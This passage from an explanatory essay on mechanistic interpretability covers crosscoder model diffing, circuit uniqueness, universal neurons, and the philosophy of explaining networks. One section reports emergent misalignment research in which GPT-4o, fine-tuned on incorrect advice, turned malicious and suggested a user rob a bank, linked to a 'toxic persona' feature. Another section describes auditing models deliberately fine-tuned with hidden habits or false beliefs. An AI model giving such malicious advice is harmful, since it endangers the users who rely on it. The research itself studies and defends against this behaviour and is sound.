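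*CircuitSteer* (2026) gives some support to the pragmatic view. It used circuits to steer Gemma-2-2B away from sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement. Circuits from two samples had a Jaccard index of only 0.58, but the steering directions built from them had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Both directions reduced sycophancy by almost the same amount, so someone who only wanted less flattery could have used either circuit.

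Control can also be misleading. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons that affected how a small model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons influenced the answer but, as far as the test showed, carried no information about the particular city.

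Yavuz also examined a demonstration by Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". He tried similar questions on three smaller models, copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question and testing all 4,096 subsets of those neurons. Copying all 12 activations made the models prefer the other answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common each had the same effect.

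Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only four of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs another test. If it holds up, the number of explanations that fit may depend on how close the model was to giving a different answer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, rather than only the one the method happened to find. For the XOR network, the report would say that *A* and *B* are enough, and that *C* and *D* are also enough. This is more informative than reporting either circuit alone, because readers can predict that the network will still work if either pair is removed.

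## How a chat model differs from the model it was trained from

Companies usually make a chat model by training a base model to predict ordinary text, then training it further, or fine-tuning it, to hold a conversation. Given the question "When were you scared?", a base model may carry on with more questions, as if writing a questionnaire, while the chat model answers. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training, so explaining what it changed may be easier than explaining a whole network. Researchers call comparing the two models "model diffing", after the tools programmers use to compare two versions of a file.

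A checksum is the easiest way to tell the two models apart. A toy version could multiply each weight by its position in the file, add the products and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. The weights 3, 5 and 2 give 3 + 10 + 6 = 19, and changing the last weight to 4 gives 25. SHA-256, a common real checksum, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so two different files are very unlikely to share one by chance.

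But a checksum doesn't show how similar two models are. Changing a single weight produces a completely different checksum, so the chat model's checksum is no closer to its base model's than to an unrelated model's. Checksums differ even between networks that behave identically, such as the XOR network before and after someone rescales one of its neurons.

### One dictionary for two models

To find differences that people might understand, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one dictionary on two models at once. They called it a crosscoder. It reads both models' activations on the same text and computes a single list of amounts, *z*. It then rebuilds each model's activations with a separate set of directions. Leaving out constants,

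*ĥ*(base) = *z*₁*b*₁ + *z*₂*b*₂ + …

*ĥ*(chat) = *z*₁*c*₁ + *z*₂*c*₂ + …

where *b*₁ and *c*₁ are the directions of the first feature in the base and chat models. Training reduces the squared errors of both copies plus a penalty:

λ × [*z*₁(‖*b*₁‖ + ‖*c*₁‖) + *z*₂(‖*b*₂‖ + ‖*c*₂‖) + …]

Here ‖*b*₁‖ is the length of *b*₁. Unlike in the sparse autoencoders described earlier, the lengths can vary. If a feature helps rebuild only the chat model's activations, a base direction adds to the penalty without improving either copy, so training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers can therefore sort the features with the score

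½ × [1 + (‖*c*‖ − ‖*b*‖) / max(‖*b*‖, ‖*c*‖)]

A feature scores 0.5 if its directions in the two models are equally long, 1 if it has no direction in the base model, and 0 if it has none in the chat model.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, a large one shared by both models and one of between four and five thousand features specific to each. Some features specific to the base model represented conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have. However, the researchers could not immediately make sense of most of the model-specific features, and they presented the work as preliminary. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features tend to fire often and to respond to several unrelated things.

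### Chat features that the base model also had

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of their crosscoder's 73,728 features, 3,176 scored at least 0.9 and so seemed to exist only in the chat model. The researchers suspected that the penalty had created many of these differences and described two ways this could happen.

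In the first, called complete shrinkage, the base model has the feature but uses it weakly. Suppose the feature's direction has length 1 in the chat model and should have length 0.1 in the base model. The crosscoder's penalty uses the sum of the two lengths, so keeping the base direction adds 0.1. If the penalty instead treated the two directions as one long direction, keeping it would add only √(1² + 0.1²) − 1, or about 0.005. Because the crosscoder penalizes weak directions so much more, training may delete one that the copy needs.

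The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared feature into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. A shared feature with an amount of 5 and length 1 in each model adds 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 to the penalty, before multiplying by λ. The two separate features, each with an amount of 5 and length 1, also add 5 + 5 = 10. They reconstruct the activations equally well too, so the training objective doesn't favor the single shared feature.

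To check for both problems, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only feature and found the multiple of its chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations. They divided this by the best multiple for the chat model. For example, suppose that when a feature fires, its concept is always present at strength 2 in the chat model, but is present at that strength only half the time in the base model. The best multiple is 2 for the chat model and 1 for the base model, so the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it.

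They could also tell which problem had occurred from where the feature appears in the base activations. After shrinkage, it is in the part that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and after decoupling, it is in the part that other features rebuilt.

Of the 3,176 features, 2,132 (67 per cent) had a ratio above 0.6, so the base model had them too. The researchers then trained a crosscoder without the penalty, which kept only the largest amounts across a batch of texts, much like the TopK dictionaries described earlier. This method favours one shared feature over a pair of duplicates because the pair uses two places. It produced 134 chat-only features, and only one had a ratio above 0.6.

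The original method also did badly on four other pairs of models, where between 49.5 and 98.3 per cent of the apparently new features were false. The corrected method's error rate was never above 13.4 per cent. But for two of the pairs, in which developers had fine-tuned a model for medicine or for reasoning, it found no features that scored at least 0.9, so its lack of errors there is weak evidence of its accuracy.

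### What chat training gave Gemma

The features that remained are easier to understand. One fires strongly on questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Another fires when the user says something false. Several concern different reasons for refusing. One responds to insulting stereotypes about a nationality but not at all to a question about building a bomb. Others respond to jokes, requests for a summary, or the length of answer the user wants.

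Minder and colleagues tested whether such features matter by trying to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's. They added the contributions of selected features to the base model's middle-layer activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 highest-scoring features from the corrected crosscoder and split them in half by score. Near the start of a reply, the higher-scoring half closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the lower-scoring half closed 6 per cent. In the original crosscoder, features with higher scores did not have larger effects.

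This is good evidence that the corrected scores identify differences the chat model uses, but the account is incomplete. Adding all the features closed 78 per cent of the gap near the start of a reply but only 59 per cent over whole replies, where adding the part the crosscoder had failed to rebuild closed slightly more. The later layers always came from the chat model, so the test can't detect what fine-tuning changed there.

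Much of what makes Gemma behave like a chat model can also be described more simply, because it depends on what the model computes at a few fixed places in the text. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. When the researchers used the chat model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else, the predictions were at least as close to the chat model's as with the high-scoring half of the features.

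Fine-tuning may not have created a feature just because the feature is missing from the base model's half of the dictionary. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. In the original crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features that pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two features fired mostly in different contexts, so the two models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it at different times. Barez and colleagues add that a feature's direction may rotate during fine-tuning, which can make an old feature look new. They advise treating every model-specific feature as a hypothesis.

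In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues try to separate the effects of new training from those of new text. They start with a dictionary for the base model and fine-tune the dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe three stages of the dictionary's training: first on the base model with the new text, then on the fine-tuned model with the old text, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the new text. Features that appear only at the last stage probably come from the model's fine-tuning, since neither the new text nor the new model alone was enough to produce them.

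### Comparing models from different companies

A base model and its chat version have the same design, but new models often differ in design from older ones. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models with different designs, using a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model in advance. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and a mechanism for refusing copyrighted material in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Reserving features could also encourage false differences, so these findings need the same checks as the Gemma findings.

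Barez and colleagues describe another 2026 method, which compares what the models compute. It trains a correction to the base model's layers of neurons until they behave like the fine-tuned model's layers. This could reveal a change in how a model transforms its activations even if its features stay the same.

If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can compare only what its models write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tests such a comparison on 1,000 real user prompts. A language model reads both models' answers and proposes differences of the form "Model A does X more", and another language model checks the proposals against pairs of answers. According to Barez and colleagues, this worked about as well on many measures as running the answers through a sparse autoencoder, and it found more general differences in behaviour. An explanation has to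 account for these differences, but the method doesn't show how either model produces them.

### Cats in a model trained on numbers

Fine-tuning on one narrow topic can leave a trace that is surprisingly easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies 33 models that researchers had deliberately given odd habits or false beliefs. The method runs 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averages the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

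average of [*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)]

The texts are unrelated to the topic of the fine-tuning. One can then convert the average activation difference into words, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations and see what the model writes.

One model had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. Its average difference from the original model translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When this difference was added, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced text about cat coffee.

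The study gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to identify what each model had been trained for. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. But for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it described training in technical cookery and scored 3 out of 5. That description identifies the topic but not which claims about cakes the model gets wrong.

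Removing the average difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning text and better on unrelated text. So the trace affects the models' behavior as well as revealing their training history. The study attributes the trace to training on examples that all share one theme, and found that mixing in ordinary text mostly removed it. Fine-tuning on varied conversations may not leave such a clear trace, so the method may work less well on a commercial chatbot than on these 33 models.

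### Bad car advice and the toxic persona

Other researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result by training it on incorrect advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, but not by training it on correct advice. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

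To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's original training. They used it both before and after fine-tuning to measure how active each feature was as the model answered 44 test questions. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. Then they turned up each one in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that produced the most malicious answers without making the model incoherent.

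The most effective feature was one the researchers called the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed their malicious answers. The second result is more important, because many kinds of damage might make a model behave badly, and the researchers had searched through 1,000 features for ones that did. Turning down an irrelevant feature is much less likely to make several badly behaved models behave well again.

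The toxic persona feature was already in the dictionary before anyone fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, so an inventory of features would list it for both the well-behaved model and the malicious one. The two models differed in how active the feature was. A method that looks only for features exclusive to one model could miss this difference.

Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding bad answers without showing it any examples of them. A reward is a single number and carries little information, yet this model became malicious too. They think this suggests that the broader misbehaviour is easy to induce, perhaps because the model already represents malicious characters. The misbehaviour is also easy to reverse, since training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it in the model trained on insecure code.

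### Neurons that recur in every GPT-2

Two models can also have some components in common without either being a copy of the other. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured how closely the activations of every pair of neurons matched over 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts that consistently fired on the same inputs. Most of these were easy to interpret and fell into a few families. Some switch off attention heads, some make the model more or less certain about the next token, and some raise or lower the probability of a whole set of tokens.

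*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that universal neurons appear early in training and mostly remain universal. Ablating them changed the models' predictions, while ablating all the other neurons together had little effect. The second result is surprising if the other neurons are as numerous as Gurnee and colleagues found, and it would be worth repeating with other ablation methods.

Features may recur across models more widely than neurons do. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence for this. In a crosscoder trained on three models of increasing size, they also found that the early layers of all three tended to share features, as did the late layers. In the middle layers, the smallest model differed from the two larger ones. Gemma and its chat version are much more closely related, and they shared about 85 per cent of the corrected crosscoder's features.

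If five models have every feature on a list, the list can't by itself identify one of them, however long it is. Features that only some of the models have can identify one in combination. For example, if only the first and second models have one feature, and only the second and third have another, then only the second has both.

But shared features can explain a great deal. If all five GPT-2 models continue a repeated phrase because of similar attention heads, those heads explain why each model does so. Neurons found in only one of the five would identify that model about as well as a checksum would, but they might explain very little about its behaviour, since the five models probably behave much alike.

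### When a difference explains

The toxic persona helps explain why GPT-4o, after training on bad car advice, recommends robbing a bank rather than finding freelance work. But it was active in every malicious model that Wang and colleagues examined, including those trained on bad health advice, so it can't identify the car model or explain how its answers differ from a health model's. A checksum can distinguish the two models, but researchers can't adjust it to see how the answers change.

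A difference between two models explains a difference in their behaviour only if it is real and the behaviour depends on it. The 2,132 false features in Gemma fail the first requirement because the base model had them too, so they also fail Lipton's condition that the cause be missing from the other case. A real difference may still have no effect on the behaviour, so researchers have to test it by adding it to one model or removing it from the other.

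A feature can also pass both tests and remain obscure, as may be true of many that Lindsey and colleagues found only in Claude's chat version. Socrates objected that a distinguishing mark gives knowledge only to someone who already knows the mark, and the same objection applies to a direction in activation space that nobody can interpret. Researchers could use the direction to recognise the chat model, and perhaps to change its answers, without being able to say what the model had learned from fine-tuning.

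## What current writers require of an explanation of a network

A direction that nobody can interpret may identify a chat model without explaining it. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have recently tried to say what more an explanation needs. Most require something that a list of components lacks, but they disagree about what. Some critics doubt that taking networks apart is a good way to explain them.

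### Four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for an explanation in this field. It must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as the rule a chatbot uses to pick one word from several probable ones. It must be ontic, referring only to things that exist. "The pen fell because the aether pushed it" fails this condition, because there is no aether. It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing every step from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it contains tungsten atoms" refers to real things but fails this condition, because it gives no steps. It must also be falsifiable, so that an experiment could contradict it.

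GPT-4's label "days of the week" for a neuron in GPT-2 XL meets three of these conditions. It concerns the network, the neuron exists, and the label is falsifiable, as Huang and colleagues showed when they found that the neuron didn't respond to Thursday. But the label isn't causal-mechanistic, because it leaves out how the neuron comes to fire and what its firing does. Labels for the other 307,199 neurons wouldn't supply this information, since none of them describes how one neuron acts on another.

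Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The clock algorithm gives the same remainders as a pizza network but computes them through different intermediate values, so it is only a behaviourally faithful explanation of that network.

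It is harder to check whether a feature from a dictionary really exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument about science in general. The success of theories about electrons, for example, would be a miracle if electrons didn't exist. Likewise, if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, even after interventions, the things it refers to are probably real. Predicting only the output is not enough, because Chen and colleagues' two circuits for the John and Mary task both gave the right name while sharing few connections.

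### Valid explanations and good ones

A record of every calculation a network performs on an input meets all four conditions and includes the organisation that an inventory leaves out. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call such a record a valid explanation but not a good one. To choose among valid explanations, they draw on Hempel, Thomas Kuhn, David Deutsch and probability theory for a set of virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

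| Virtue | What an explanation with this virtue does |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Makes the existing observations probable |
| Precision | Makes definite predictions that rule out a lot |
| Prior probability | Fits what people already know |
| Descriptiveness | Fits each observation taken alone |
| Co-explanation | Makes observations more probable together than separately |
| Power | Makes definite predictions about single observations |
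| Unification | Makes definite predictions about how observations go together |
| Consistency | Avoids contradicting itself |
| Simplicity | Needs few entities, a short description or a short program |
| Fruitfulness | Fits new observations too |
| Falsifiability | Makes predictions that could fail |
| Being hard to vary | Gets worse if someone changes a detail |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles |

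They define several of these mathematically. For an explanation *E* and two observations, co-explanation is

log₂ [*P*(*x*₁ and *x*₂ | *E*) / (*P*(*x*₁ | *E*) × *P*(*x*₂ | *E*))]

Suppose an explanation implies that two neurons always fire together, and do so at half of all words. At a word where both fire, the chance of each firing is ½, and the chance of both firing is also ½. Dividing the chance of both by the product of the separate chances gives ½ ÷ ¼ = 2, whose base-2 logarithm is 1. An explanation that treats the neurons as independent gives a ratio of 1 and a logarithm of 0. By this measure, a list that people read one entry at a time explains nothing about how the neurons' activity is related. A full record of the calculations also scores badly, because it treats every input separately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the record's main fault to be its lack of simplicity.

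An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases

log₂ *P*(*x* | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *x* is the data and *k* measures the explanation's complexity. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 is a good test. With invented numbers, adding "pool tables" to the label "cat faces, car fronts and cat legs" might cost 10 bits of complexity but improve the fit by 15. The edit raises the total by 5, so the old label was easy to vary. "V shapes" covers the pool table without an edit, though Cammarata's later revision suggests that it wasn't perfectly hard to vary either.

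The comparison also depends on how one measures complexity. "V shape" is a short phrase, but a program that recognises every V in a photograph might be long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the field has no agreed measure of simplicity, so their formulas are less decisive than they look.

The choice of measure matters for feature dictionaries too. Counting active entries favours large dictionaries, as in the blue square example. Counting bits penalises size, since picking out one entry among 98,304 takes seven more bits than picking out one among 768. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching to bits reduced the unwanted splitting of features, though the evidence comes from Ayonrinde's earlier work.

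They rate circuits as good on accuracy and falsifiability but poor on unification and lawfulness, because researchers usually trace the circuit for one task at a time and have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. They also wonder whether cataloguing a model's features in a dictionary differs much from naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

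### Investigating a network like an organism

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, want researchers to study networks the way biologists study how beetles interact. They object to relying on separate tools that each answer one narrow question. For example, CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, mistook an apple for a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A tool that highlights the influential part of a picture would point to the label but wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it rather than on the fruit. Researchers who investigated CLIP more systematically found neurons that respond to both pictures and writing, and knowing about these neurons makes it possible to predict similar mistakes.

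Kästner and Crook recommend that researchers coordinate several activities: breaking a behaviour into smaller functions, finding the part of the network that performs each one, and then trying to rebuild the whole. Their main example is the family of curve detectors that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied in InceptionV1. The circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 weights. Simple edge filters feed crude line detectors, which feed detectors for lines and rough curves, which feed the curve detectors.

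The researchers also considered the rival hypothesis that the neurons recognise only certain curved objects, not curves in general. When they gave the network artificial curves, the neurons responded regardless of colour or fill. Kästner and Crook call the researchers' hand-built copy of the circuit a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably fail. On its own, the copy shows only that such a mechanism could detect curves. It is convincing because the researchers had already traced the same pattern in the trained weights.

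Biologists still don't understand the brain, so critics might say that biology is a poor model for explaining networks. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers know a network's design and weights exactly and can carry out any experiment on it. Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with their microprocessor and still didn't find the adder, but they worked without the kind of hypothesis that guided the work on curves. The curve circuit is a small part of InceptionV1, while Kästner and Crook hope for explanations of whole systems.

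### Where to divide a network

Breaking a network into functions requires deciding what counts as a part. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that there is one true division. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and a component at one level, such as a firing neuron, has its own mechanism at the level below, with neither level more real than the other. They would judge a division by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

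By this standard, a researcher can accept both the attention heads in the John and Mary circuit and the pieces of weight that Bushnaq and colleagues found spread over several heads. The heads were good enough to predict that repeating both names would cause GPT-2 small to make mistakes. Someone who wanted to edit the weights precisely might do better with the smaller pieces. But the clock and pizza accounts of the same network describe it at the same level and predict different errors after damage, so a researcher can't accept both just because each is useful for something.

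Williams and colleagues also point out that "feature" can mean either the thing inside the network that carries information, which philosophers call the vehicle, or what that thing represents, which they call the content. The vehicle of Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature is a direction in its activations, and the supposed content is the bridge. Steering is good evidence that the direction affects Claude's answers. But if most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge, researchers may have found a real vehicle and misdescribed its content.

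### The steps from a representation to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues break explanation into a series of inferences, and the John and Mary circuit illustrates each one. Researchers first choose what kind of object to study, and Hu and colleagues say they should treat that choice as a hypothesis. Wang, Variengien and colleagues chose attention heads, but GPT-2 small also relied on its later layers of neurons, so the heads were only part of the explanation.

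Researchers next ask whether the network uses the information a component represents. In human vision, scientists can read an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people classify the object. In GPT-2 small, patching showed that later heads depend on the position of the first "John" and hardly at all on the name itself.

A component can matter without its role being clear, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. When scientists suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, its singing immediately gets worse, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change probably disrupts other regions that normally produce the song. The role of the S-inhibition heads in the name circuit is clearer, because they make the name movers attend less to "John".

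The next requirement is organisation, or how the roles depend on one another. Mice that are preparing a movement show related activity in both halves of the brain. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern, but when they silenced both, activity didn't recover in time. So each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which nobody could have learned from a list of what each side does.

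Finally, researchers look for what stays constant across networks or over training. In the Pythia models, the steps of the name circuit stayed much the same even when different heads came to perform them. Such a result can lead researchers to reconsider what they chose to study, since the steps may be a better object than the heads. It can also lead them to ignore what is peculiar to one network, such as the extra factor in the pizza algorithm, which they need to explain that network's errors.

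An unlabelled list of GPT-2 small's 144 heads covers only the beginning of this path, and it doesn't justify the choice of heads. Labelling what each head attends to, or what information its output contains, extends the list to what the network represents but doesn't show that the network uses this information. Adding each head's role would require experiments, and the list would still omit how the roles fit together. Hu and colleagues add that every step depends on the method of measurement, as the varying faithfulness scores for this circuit illustrate.

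### Explaining a network by its training

Konrad Kording, who had studied the microprocessor with Jonas, and Timothy Lillicrap proposed a different kind of explanation in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), based on the network's architecture, objective and learning rule. All three can fit in a short program, however many weights the trained network has.

The experiments on GPT-4o show the appeal and the limits of this idea. The model's architecture and learning rule were presumably the same whether it trained on good advice or bad, so an explanation of why only the bad advice made it malicious has to include the training data. Such an explanation accounts for the contrast without anyone looking inside the model, but it doesn't explain why bad advice about cars led to suggestions about robbing banks. The toxic persona feature helps to explain that.

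Kästner and Crook answer that what needs explaining is the structure a network learns, which programmers don't specify. The models of fly vision support this view, since the same wiring and training could produce cells that preferred opposite directions of motion. Lillicrap and Kording could regard such differences as accidents and explain what all the networks have in common. That is reasonable for a theory of learning, but an engineer predicting one network's mistakes can't ignore them. The two approaches can also help each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that research on how networks develop during training will supply the general laws that circuit research lacks.

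### Doubts that a short explanation exists

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can reduce a large model to a compact mechanistic account. The work on Claude gives their view some support, since researchers got satisfying insight from its attribution graphs for only a minority of prompts.

Williams and colleagues reject the related charge that the field is reductionist, because a mechanistic explanation doesn't have to favour the lowest level. That is true, but it doesn't show that a short account exists at a higher level. Kästner and Crook offer evidence that such an account sometimes exists. The curve circuit's 50,000 weights implement an algorithm that its discoverers could describe in a few sentences, partly because the same pattern recurs for each orientation. But curves may be an unusually easy case,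 and it is unknown whether a language model's knowledge of law or medicine has similar regularities.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the field depends on an unproved assumption, which they call explanatory optimism. The weak form of this assumption is that people can understand most of a network's important behaviour. It would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which people couldn't understand even with unlimited effort or translation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that the assumption is true, and they say a convincing argument against it should lead researchers to reconsider their work. Hendrycks and Hiscott question the assumption, though they haven't proved that short explanations are impossible.

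### Judging methods by what people can do with them

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind decided in 2025 to judge methods by their usefulness on practical tasks. On one task, detecting harmful intentions in users' requests, sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations using labelled examples.

This standard has the advantage that a method can clearly fail it, even if its explanations are appealing. Merullo and colleagues' account of GPT-2 medium meets the standard, because they used the account to identify which heads to adjust to make the model far more accurate on the colour task.

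Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat practical usefulness as a kind of fruitfulness, which is one of several virtues an explanation can have. Hu and colleagues' distinction between information a model represents and information it uses shows why usefulness can't be the only virtue. A probe may detect harmful requests perfectly from information the model never uses, and such a probe is useful but explains nothing about the model's answer. Usefulness also can't distinguish between two different circuits that are equally good for steering a model away from flattery.

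A method's ranking also depends on the task. To train a probe, researchers need to know what they are looking for and have examples of it. But researchers found GPT-4o's toxic persona in a feature dictionary without having to guess beforehand that such a feature existed.
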